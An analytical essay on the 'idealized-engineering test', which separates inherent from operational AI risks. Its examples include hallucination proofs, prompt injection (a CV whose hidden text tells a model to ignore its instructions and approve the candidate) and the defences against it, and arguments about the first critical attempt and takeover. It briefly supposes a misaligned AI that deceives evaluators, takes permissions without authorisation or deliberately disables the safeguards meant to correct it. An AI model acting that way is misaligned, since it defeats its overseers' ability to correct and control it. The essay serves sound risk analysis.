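# The idealized-engineering test for inherent AI risk

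## What the test asks and what "inherent" means

The idealized-engineering test is a thought experiment for sorting the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by whether better engineering could remove them. A risk is inherent in a kind of AI if it would remain even when the developers had unlimited time, skill, computing power and care. Otherwise the risk is operational, meaning that it comes from how people now build and run such systems, which they could in principle do better. The imagined developers' resources and abilities make up the idealization. The kind of AI under examination, together with its abilities and its use, is the system class. The class has to stay the same throughout the test, because otherwise someone could remove any risk by replacing the dangerous system with a harmless one.

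People who reason in this way have no shared name for it, so "idealized-engineering test" is a label of convenience. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer sets aside whether a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than people across the board, would want to follow instructions. He argues that people would still find it hard to instruct it sensibly. This is a small version of the test, which assumes that one thing has gone well and examines the problems that remain. The full version assumes that much more has gone well at once.

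A hypothetical case shows why the answer matters. A company offers anyone a program that designs molecules to any specification. A student follows a design that the program has wrongly marked as harmless, and ends up in hospital. A poisoner orders a toxin, receives exactly what the order described, and uses it. Better engineering, through better data, better toxicity prediction and more testing, could help prevent accidents like the student's, but it would also give the poisoner a better toxin. To stop the poisoner, the company would have to offer something else, perhaps a program that refuses some requests. Anyone who thinks no such substitute would be adequate has a reason to doubt the project itself, not just how well it is engineered.

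Similar doubts arise about AI in general. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) finds it unclear whether anyone will ever be able to guarantee in advance that machines with general intelligence are stable and obedient. Bess would welcome postponing such machines indefinitely until someone can, but does not expect humankind to do so. Strictly, this is a doubt about guarantees. A machine might be perfectly safe even if nobody could show this beforehand, in which case it would have no inherent risk and the only reason to wait would be that we didn't know it was safe.

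### Capability, alignment and the counterfactual

A system's capability is what it can do, and it matters to the test because harm can come from too little of it or from plenty. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorts hazards, or potential sources of harm, partly by whether a model fails at something people want, as in the student's accident, or succeeds at something they do not want, as in the poisoning. When modelling the risk of biological weapons, Chin lists the model's capability itself as the hazard, reasoning that the same ability serves medical research.

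A reasonable first guess is that failures are operational risks and harms from capability are inherent ones, because unlimited engineering skill would fix the failures and strengthen the abilities. This does not hold in every case if some failures would remain despite any amount of skill, or if developers can block a dangerous ability without losing the useful one.

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what people want it to pursue. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, describes the problem of alignment as a mismatch between the true intentions of humans and the AI's understanding and behaviour. The molecule program does what the poisoner intends, so it is perfectly aligned with the poisoner but badly misaligned with everyone else's interests. Anyone making a claim about alignment therefore needs to specify whose intentions count. Misalignment does not fit neatly on either side of Chin's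 division, because a misaligned system might very competently do something nobody asked for. Much of the interest of the test lies in whether this is a defect of workmanship that unlimited skill would repair, or whether it comes with building capable systems at all.

The test is also a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen under conditions that do not hold. No developer has unlimited time, so nobody can run the test as an experiment. People can still reason about counterfactuals, and often do it well. If a traveller says "if I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught the train", a friend can check this against the timetable. But "if I had left early enough to catch the train, I would have caught it" is true whatever the timetable, and therefore useless. The test becomes circular in the same way when the imagined developers' unlimited skill already includes the ability to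 make the system harmless. This mistake is especially likely when the test is applied to risks from misalignment.

### Minai's five classes

Ali Minai, an AI researcher at the University of Cincinnati, draws a similar distinction in an essay for the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily. Minai divides the risks of AI into five classes, four operational and one essential, and leaves the essential risks for a promised second part. "Essential" here means roughly what "inherent" means in the test. On Minai's count, most kinds of AI risk come from how people make and use the technology.

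Language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes confabulate (engineers more often say "hallucinate"), producing false statements as fluently as true ones. Minai describes the models as "inherently prone" to this, yet classifies the risk as operational. This strains the classification, because if the proneness is inherent, it is unclear how better engineering could remove the risk.

There are at least two ways to make the statements consistent. The first is to specify the class of system. A language model continues a text with words that its training makes likely, and likely words are not always true. If the class is "language models", the tendency to confabulate may well be inherent. If the class is "AI systems that answer questions", engineers can replace the language model with something else, so the risk can be operational. The second way is to separate the fault from the harm.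 The model still confabulates, but a second program or a person checks each answer before anyone acts on it, so the tendency is inherent while the risk is not. The first reading supports looking for a new kind of system, while the second supports paying for checks. The readings also differ in what would count against them, since a proof that every language model must sometimes hallucinate would not weaken the second.

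So Minai's classification needs a definite class of system and a definite harm, and the words "operational" and "essential" do not specify either one by themselves.

### Three uses of "inherent"

Some of the confusion comes from the word, which has settled meanings elsewhere that do not fit the test.

In auditing, inherent risk is the risk before an organisation applies any controls, which are measures to prevent or catch losses, such as requiring two signatures on a cheque. The risk that remains with controls in place is called residual risk. The idealized-engineering test instead uses "inherent" for the risk that remains in the best case, when everything has been done to reduce it.

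The auditor's baseline of no controls is hard to specify. To imagine a warehouse with no controls against theft, an auditor would remove the cameras and stock counts, but it is unclear whether to remove the locks, the walls and the law against stealing too. The staff may be honest because the manager checked their references, so the auditor might also have to imagine different staff. Removing everything leaves no warehouse to assess, and stopping sooner gives a figure that depends on the stopping point. There are also no loss records from a warehouse without any controls. The idealized-engineering test has the same two problems, although it imagines perfect engineering instead of no controls. Someone applying it has to decide which features are engineering, and so can be improved, and which belong to the system itself. Nobody has ever observed a perfectly engineered system, either.

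China's AI safety governance framework uses "inherent" in another sense. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version in 2024 and the current one, version 3.0, in September 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), inherent risks come from models and algorithms, from data and from AI systems, and are separate from risks that arise in applications. Version 2.0 added a third category, derivative risks, for wider effects on society, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps all three categories and now traces inherent risks to models, algorithms,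 data, and computing facilities with their operating environment.

These categories sort risks by where they start, not by whether anyone can remove them. The Chinese word translated as "inherent", *neisheng*, is closer to "arising from within". TC260's list of inherent risks includes developers' failure to record where their training data came from, which they could fix by keeping records, and the danger that foreign export controls will cut off the supply of chips, which is hardly a property of AI. A later part of the same framework sets out safeguards against inherent risks.

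The Chinese usage comes close to the test's at one point. When TC260 introduces the categories, it says that technical defects and weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and facilities are unavoidable. Its entry on hallucination then gives two explanations: the theory and technology still need a breakthrough, and statistical judgements can never be absolutely reliable. Unlimited time and skill might bring such a breakthrough, so the first explanation makes hallucination operational in the test's sense. The second would make some of it inherent, at least for systems that work statistically. TC260 does not need to choose between them, because both causes lie inside the model. It therefore classifies hallucination as inherent while Minai classifies it as operational, even though the two may agree on the facts.

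Many people who worry about advanced AI would name loss of control first if asked for an inherent risk. In 2024, TC260 listed the danger of AI seizing control from humans under ethics, among the risks of application. Version 3.0 classifies escape from human control as a derivative risk, but classifies deception of evaluators by a model and unauthorised taking of system permissions as inherent risks. The framework does not show that TC260 considers deception incurable or blames loss of control on sloppy work, though a reader who took "inherent" in the test's sense would conclude both.

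### Notation, with invented numbers

A little notation keeps these meanings apart. Let R(S, E) be the risk of system class S under engineering conditions E. The risk may be an expected number of harms in a year, or the probability of one particular catastrophe, provided that the harm and the period stay the same from one set of conditions to the next. Write E now for present practice and E* for the ideal conditions. Then:

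remainder = R(S, E*)

operational part = R(S, E now) − R(S, E*)

The two add up to the present risk, R(S, E now). A risk is inherent to the extent that there is a remainder.

In the earlier molecule example, S is a program that designs any molecule for anyone who asks, and the harm is a serious poisoning. The figures below are made up and show expected poisonings per year. The first column is for the program with no warnings or toxicity checks, which is the auditor's baseline.

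| | No controls | Present practice (E now) | Ideal conditions (E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents from wrong designs | 23 | 8 | 0 |
| Deliberate poisonings | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 3 |

The remainder is 3 and the operational part is 10 − 3 = 7. An auditor would report an inherent risk of 25 and a residual risk of 10. A classifier using TC260's categories would use the middle column and call the 8 accidents inherent, because they start in the model, and the 2 deliberate poisonings a risk of application. The test gives nearly the opposite result, because perfect engineering eliminates every accident and leaves only deliberate poisonings. "The inherent risk of this program" may therefore be 25, 8 or 3, and quoting one of these figures to someone who expects another will badly mislead them.

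Perfect engineering prevents 8 accidents, but the operational part is only 7 because the perfected program also designs better toxins, which leads to one more deliberate poisoning. The operational part is therefore a net figure, and it can be negative. If perfecting the program raised deliberate poisonings to 14, the remainder would be 14 and the operational part would be 10 − 14 = −4. Improving the program would then make it more dangerous, so a company would be wrong to answer complaints by promising improvements.

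For a catastrophe that has never happened, R has to be a probability, but the arithmetic is the same. If the chance over some period is 5% under present practice and 2% under ideal conditions, the remainder is two percentage points and the operational part is three. For poisonings, someone could estimate the middle column of the table from hospital data, but there are no such data for a catastrophe that has not occurred. The figure for E* is a judgement in both cases.

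Even the 3 in the table depends on a choice about S, which is to treat a program that can refuse the poisoner as a different product. If refusing dangerous requests counts as good engineering of the same product, the 3 might fall close to zero, and almost all of the risk would be reclassified as operational without any change in the world.

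## Choosing the system, the harm and the usefulness to hold fixed

Anyone applying the test must first tell the imagined perfect engineers what class of system to build, what harm to prevent and how useful the system must be at a minimum. The minimum is easy to forget, but without it every risk counts as operational, because the engineers could prevent any harm by building something that does nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, gives the example of a sponge. A sponge is very safe, but it can't stop another developer from building a lethal AI a few months later, which is what he wants a safe AI for. The minimum also rules out the extreme case, which is not deploying a system at all.

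Yudkowsky's purpose requires a very high minimum usefulness. He thinks that only a very capable system could achieve it, and that any system that capable would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Someone who wants AI to sort holiday photographs can set a much lower minimum. The two could agree about every fact and still disagree over whether "AI" is inherently dangerous.

The notation can carry the minimum too. Let U(d) be the usefulness of a design d, and u the least usefulness that will do. Then:

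remainder = the smallest R(d) among designs d in class S with U(d) ≥ u

Raising u can only rule out designs, so it cannot lower the remainder. In the molecule example, the remainder is 3 poisonings a year if customers want every order filled as well as possible. If they would accept a program no better at toxins than today's, the ideal engineers could keep deliberate poisonings at 2 a year.

Choosing the harm requires the same care. The theorems about hallucination cover errors but not the harm they cause, so judging the risk also requires knowing how often people act on the errors and what happens when they do.

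### Hallucination, and whether the model must answer

Two sets of proofs about hallucination seem to conflict. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) concludes that nobody can eliminate it from language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states that it is inevitable only for base models, which have had only their first training on a large body of text.

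Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a computable function, a procedure that takes in a string of text, always finishes, and returns another string. The truth is also a computable function, f, which gives each question its one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some question on which it differs from f. The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

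1. List the models as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training.
2. List all possible questions in the same way.
3. Make a table of every model's answer to every question.
4. Define f so that its answer to question 0 differs from model 0's, its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on down the diagonal.
5. A computer can work out f by running the relevant model and altering the answer, so f is computable, and every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

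Here is a corner of such a table with invented answers. The truth adds one to each number on the diagonal.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 3 | 7 |
| Model 1 | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Truth (f) | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Each model here answers every question correctly except its own diagonal question. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the construction by making f's answer to question i differ from the answers of models 0 through i, so model 2 is wrong about question 2 and every question after it. Since the list may consist of a single model and its training stages, the result covers any computable language model.

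The proof is correct, but it constructs the truth after the models, specifically to contradict them. It therefore shows that no model is right about every possible truth. If a computable truth f is fixed in advance, f itself gives all the right answers, and it would count as a language model under the broad definition that Xu and colleagues use. The difficulty for engineers is finding it. Other questions cannot be settled in general by any computer, such as whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which Xu and colleagues list among the problems on which every model will fail. A system that must answer all such questions will get some of them wrong, whoever builds it.

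Even infinitely many errors may not matter much. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger theorem, that there is one fixed set of acceptable answers for which every language model answers infinitely many inputs wrongly. As the title indicates, these errors can still be made statistically negligible. Suppose people ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 30 onward makes infinitely many mistakes, but a user will meet one only about once in a billion questions.

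The test's most important assumption is that the model has to answer. Because f gives the only correct output, "I don't know" normally counts as a mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that get further information about the truth from an outside source such as a database. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly requires an answer. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. It counts silence or refusal as failure, even though a person would also fail at this and no one would be harmed.

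Kalai and colleagues ask how often base models err, mainly on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where knowing other people's doesn't help predict a stranger's. They start from Alan Turing's estimate that the chance the next item will be new is roughly the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about a fifth of later statements will concern people whose birthday was not in that text. A base model imitates its training text, where birthdays appear without hedging, so it also gives these people's birthdays confidently and is nearly always wrong.

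Hence the rule of thumb that if 20% of the facts appear once, the model will get at least about 20% wrong. The theorem has some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers open to any question, 364 for birthdays. With s at 20% and δ at zero, a hundred million examples give a lower bound of 18%, close to the rule of thumb. A million examples give only 7.7%.

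The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model puts on the outputs it rates as likely with how often those outputs occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its score by rescaling its probabilities. This is why fitting a model to text produces errors even when the text contains none. A model that does not err must have a large δ, which later training can produce. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that could never hallucinate. It consists of a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

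Kalai and colleagues attribute chatbots' continued guessing to the way developers grade them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing always has a higher expected score. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 points from answering, which is more than the zero for "I don't know" only when p is above 0.9. Developers could adopt this grading now, so whatever share of hallucination comes from current grading is operational.

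So for base models, or for systems that must answer every question, hallucination is inherent. For systems that may decline, the answer depends on the minimum usefulness required. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain reduced hallucination to 0% in the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Ideal engineers could presumably recover that 10%. They could not supply a birthday that nobody recorded, but a system that declines that question gives up nothing that engineers could have provided. Medical diagnosis is harder because the evidence seldom makes a diagnosis certain. A system that is useful to doctors therefore has to answer at something like 90% confidence, and even if that confidence is perfectly judged, up to one such answer in ten will be wrong. Ideal engineering would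 not remove these errors, which doctors make too.

### Instructions and data

Some risks come with a particular architecture, which engineers are free to abandon. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a language model was only supposed to read. For example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published it in December 2025.

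In the older attack in the title, an attacker types a command into a web form and a database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine can never treat the input as a command. David C argues that a language model has no comparable separation, because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the models "inherently confusable" deputies, where a deputy is a program that an attacker can trick into using privileges the attacker lacks.

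"Inherently" is a fair word for language models as developers now build them, but *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that receives instructions and data in different forms. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. ASIDE rotates the numbers for data tokens by a fixed amount, so the same word gets different numbers depending on its role. This weakens the claim that no distinction is possible inside a model, though it is less reliable than a parameterised query, which prevents a database from running data as commands. The model still has to learn to treat the rotated tokens as data, and it could learn this imperfectly.

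Other designers leave the model confusable and put the separation around it, as David C also recommends. One example is CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it treats the model as a black box and adds a layer of ordinary software that checks where data came from before allowing each action. Some risk remains, partly because the layer runs plans written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and some of Python's features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a purpose-built language instead, which engineers with unlimited time would build.

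If the class is "language models that read everything as one stream of text", the confusion may well be inherent. If it is "AI assistants", much of the risk is operational, though the usefulness we require limits how much of it can be removed. Under a rule that David C quotes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An assistant that follows this rule while reading a stranger's email cannot leak its owner's files. It also cannot move the owner's meeting to Thursday at the stranger's request, which is the kind of task many people want an assistant to do. If the minimum usefulness includes acting on strangers' requests, some of those requests will be dishonest. Human secretaries have the same problem, so this part of the risk comes with the job, whether a person or an AI does it.

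### Agency

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to get many of the benefits of AI without agents. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One component, the world model, generates theories to account for observations. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is correct.

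Bengio and colleagues think that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, loses most of the ability to act, and is supposed to have no goals. Each query has one correct probability given the theories, so a fully trained system would have no room to choose an answer for its effects. A forecast could still have effects, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. They propose asking instead for the probability in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. More computing power should also make the system safer by bringing it closer to the correct probabilities. They expect more power to make agents less safe, because agents can use it to exploit any gap between the goal people set and what they meant.

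Whether this makes the risk of losing control operational depends on whether agency is part of the class. If the class is "AI that speeds up scientific research", a Scientist AI is a better design, and accidental loss of control was an operational risk all along, provided the research plan works. If the class is "AI that carries out almost any task on its own", which Bengio and colleagues say the leading companies are trying to build, a Scientist AI is a different product, and its safety doesn't show that those agents can be made safe. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely each action proposed by an agent is to cause harm and blocks the ones that are too risky. That counts as better engineering of agents, but a guardrail that blocks every action with any chance of harm will block nearly everything, leaving the agent almost useless.

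No class is objectively correct, but some reasons for choosing one are better than others. A health ministry that wants new drugs does not need agency, so it should leave agency out of the class. A company deciding whether to improve its agents or withdraw them should include it. So should anyone forecasting what people will build, because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, competition favours systems that act with more autonomy. It would be a mistake to choose the class after seeing which choice gives the answer one wants.

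The choice of harm matters here as well. The Scientist AI is meant to prevent accidental loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues say that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. If the harm is any loss of control, deliberate or not, the design leaves some risk that only guardrails, security and law can reduce.

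### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

All of this assumes that we can examine an AI system's risk by describing the system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this for AI models in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to malicious web pages. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives, so a model can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most questions about safety make no sense unless we specify where and how people will use the model.

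Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They write mainly about misuse, say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, and allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

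A more direct reply in defense of the test is that the class already includes the system's use, so the test never needed risk to be a property of the model alone. The phishing argument is in fact a good example of the test. It holds one ability fixed, writing ordinary emails for anyone who asks, and shows that no improvement to the model would remove the harm. The objection does show that we can't get a verdict by substituting only a model's name for S.

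Researchers in system safety, a branch of engineering, would go further. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about the safety of software mean nothing without the context in which it runs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) includes in the system the organisations, culture and economics around the software. That may be right about safety, but it is risky advice for choosing a class, because if the class is wide enough, not deploying the AI again counts as an engineering fix. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems instead of general-purpose AI. If the class is "this hospital", replacing its general-purpose model counts as good hospital engineering, so the risk is classed as operational even if no such model could ever be safe there. Defining the class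 as "this hospital, with a general-purpose model deciding who sees a doctor first" includes the context and still lets us ask whether such a model could be safe there.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) also applies the objection to AI that goes rogue. It argues that rogueness is the distance between a model's behaviour and a line that people drew, and so is not a property of the model. But a mismatch can have lasting effects even if it depends partly on something outside the model, just as a man who is too tall for a doorway will keep hitting his head until one of the two is changed. When naming the harm, the tester needs to draw the line explicitly by saying which actions count and who could have authorised them.

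### Krueger's objection to sorting by cause

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to such sorting for a different reason, which is that it misleads people. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he says, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of that for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" suggests a villain and "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, and he thinks neither describes companies that knowingly cut corners in a race. In the discussion below the post, he adds that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. The term "operational risk" can give the same impression.

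Several people defended the old terms there. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes argued that newcomers tend to assume a story about AI killing everyone must involve someone who wanted it to, so people need a way to say that nobody did. A further defence of the idealized-engineering test is that it sorts risks by whether better engineering could remove them, not by cause. A risk that exists only because rival companies are rushing is operational, though removing it might still take an international treaty. Krueger is right that many people will hear "operational" as "easily fixed", and whoever uses the word should tell them otherwise.

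Byrnes agreed with Krueger on one point and gave an example in which two countries go to war, each with a powerful AI that does what its generals want, and everyone dies in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse. If each system is tested separately and the harm is disobedience, both pass because neither disobeys. If the class is "military AI in the hands of rival states" and the harm is human extinction, perfecting both systems leaves the danger in place and may well increase it. The specification therefore also has to state how many systems there are and who controls them.

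## Specifying unlimited time, skill and care

After specifying the system, the harm and the minimum usefulness, the tester has to say what the imagined engineers have to work with. "Unlimited time" could mean a thousand calendar years, a thousand years' worth of research labour, or permission to fail and start again a thousand times. "Skill" and "care" are just as vague. The choice of meaning can reverse the test's result even if beliefs about AI stay the same. For example, Yudkowsky thinks that people would solve alignment under one reading of "unlimited time", but that misaligned AI would still gravely threaten humanity under another.

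### Years, labour and retries

NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it should have entered orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky (2026) writes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that the best guess at the cause is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted.

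A thousand extra engineers might have suspected the valve, but they could not have observed eleven months of leaking in one week. Some faults take time to appear, and extra labour does not shorten the wait. Gillen and Barnett (2024) point out in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that much scientific work cannot run in parallel, because later steps depend on earlier discoveries. A tester who grants unlimited labour should therefore also grant enough years to use it.

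Unlimited time and labour do not include a retry, meaning another attempt after a failure by people who know what went wrong. NASA lost one probe and could build others. If a failure kills everyone, a retry would require undoing the failure, which is impossible on any budget. A critical attempt is a use of a system in which people would not survive a failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky calls the earliest one the "first critical try".

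A critical attempt differs from a deadline. A commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability* illustrates the difference with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can send a mission to deflect it, see what happens and send another, they only face a deadline. If their plan is a shield close to Earth, they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, so using the shield is a critical attempt however early they finish building it.

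### Yudkowsky's position

In 2022, Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He did not claim that any difficulty on the list was impossible, even for "merely human science and engineering", given a hundred years and unlimited retries. If people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed everything, he wrote, they would learn within a century which ideas worked. He thought the problem would still be an enormous threat to humanity by historical standards if people had unlimited safe retries but a deadline, or no deadline but only one critical attempt.

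| | Unlimited safe retries | One critical attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred years or more | Solvable | A grave threat |
| A deadline | A grave threat | The actual situation, in which he expects failure |

If unlimited time includes retries, Yudkowsky's view implies that the risk from misalignment is largely operational. If it means only unlimited years, his view implies that a large risk would remain, though he doesn't estimate its size.

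Some risk could remain even if the problem is "solvable". Yudkowsky's standard for success is low, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to anything better. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that anyone who could make extinction less than nearly certain could probably bring the chance below 5% with slightly more effort. By the test's definitions, a 4% chance of killing everyone under ideal conditions is still a very serious inherent risk.

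*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a more absolute title, but Adler's review of it describes the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could solve alignment with enough trial and error, as the pioneers of flight solved their problem, though some died before anyone designed a plane that people could control. They even want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, but not yet. *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the book's website, attributes the difficulty to "basic features of the problem". A problem can be hard by its nature and still have a solution that removes most of the risk, so this does not imply that the risk is inherent.

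### What retries are worth

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so engineers who can survive their failures have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. With 21 attempts, the chance passes 99%. Engineers with one critical attempt have a 20% chance, and waiting helps only if they use the time to improve it.

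Assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimate too low or too high. If each failure teaches the engineers something, later attempts have a better than 20% chance, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is above 89%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the engineers' approach is sound, and that an unsound approach fails every time. Ten attempts at the same approach then have a 20% chance of success, the same as one attempt, so retries help only if the engineers can learn from them or try something different.

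Much of the dispute about AI is over how far practice on weaker systems can raise the 20%. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) gives the moon landing as an example of a complex feat that people got right the first time, after practising in lower-stakes settings similar enough to teach them what they needed. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no such settings will exist, and he notes that this is a separate claim from the claim that there will be a critical attempt. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of sliding from one claim to the other. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a commenter replied that Yudkowsky's question had always been whether people would learn enough, not whether they would learn anything.

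Engineers can learn a lot from practice and still not learn enough to succeed. Suppose a project has three obstacles, and practice on weaker systems can completely overcome two of them. The third appears only in the critical attempt, where the engineers have a 20% chance of having guessed correctly. However much they learn from practice, the project's chance of success cannot exceed 20%. Yudkowsky expects AI to have obstacles like this. He thinks, for example, that a system may not have the option of successfully killing its programmers until it is already fully dangerous. Reasoning about single attempts cannot show whether AI has such obstacles, or how many.

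Yudkowsky gives the example of the Maginot Line, a very expensive chain of forts that France began building in 1929. French planners thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes, which would leave time to move French troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through too fast for that, and France fell. France had spent eleven years preparing and got one attempt. But as another commenter observed, Germany's attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded.

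Some people hope to make the critical attempt one that developers can recover from if it fails. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes safeguards that would let developers catch and correct a misaligned model even after deploying it. This works only if the safeguards survive the failure. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that they could fix faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, cutting off the radio link they needed to repair it, and they never regained contact. A misaligned AI might deliberately disable the safeguards meant to correct it.

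Carlsmith suggests avoiding some critical attempts altogether. He ties them to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. This advantage might belong to a single system, a group of systems that could coordinate, or many systems that each sought power in the same period without coordinating. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system gets it, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. He expects the other two forms to be harder to avoid if AI development continues unabated, particularly if people need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs.

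The tester should say whether one developer is ideal or all of them are, because a perfect developer of one system may have no control over how strong everyone else is. The tester should also say how many critical attempts the period contains, since Carlsmith notes that more may follow the first as people build more powerful systems. If ten attempts each have a 90% chance of going well, all ten go well with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. A longer period can therefore increase the total risk by adding critical attempts, even though additional survivable attempts give developers more chances to succeed.

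### Parnas and the missile shield

The computer scientist David Parnas applied much the same test to the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s. The project, nicknamed Star Wars, followed President Reagan's 1983 call for scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Computers would track missiles in flight and direct weapons to shoot them down. Parnas sat on a panel that advised the project on computing, but he resigned in June 1985 and published his reasons. They had nothing to do with any dislike of defence work, as he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

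*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In most mechanical systems, small changes in input cause small changes in output. An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of ten and twenty tonnes knows roughly how it will behave with fifteen. A large program has an enormous number of possible states, and a small change in input can cause a large change in output, so programmers who test one case may learn nothing about the next. In practice they make software reliable by trial and error, releasing a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough and correcting the rest while people use it. Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

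Missile defence would allow almost none of this. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war. The enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day, and the war would be over before anyone could correct the program. Better methods would reduce errors but not eliminate them, and using them well depends on experience with similar systems, which nobody had. Parnas concludes that he "could not do it" even with "all the resources" he wanted. He did not expect another twenty years of research to change that.

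Parnas assumes that the builders of a missile shield have money, skill and years to work, but concludes that they still could not make it trustworthy without realistic tests and a chance to make corrections. Like Bess's doubt about general AI, his conclusion is only about trust, since the shield might still have worked in a real attack.

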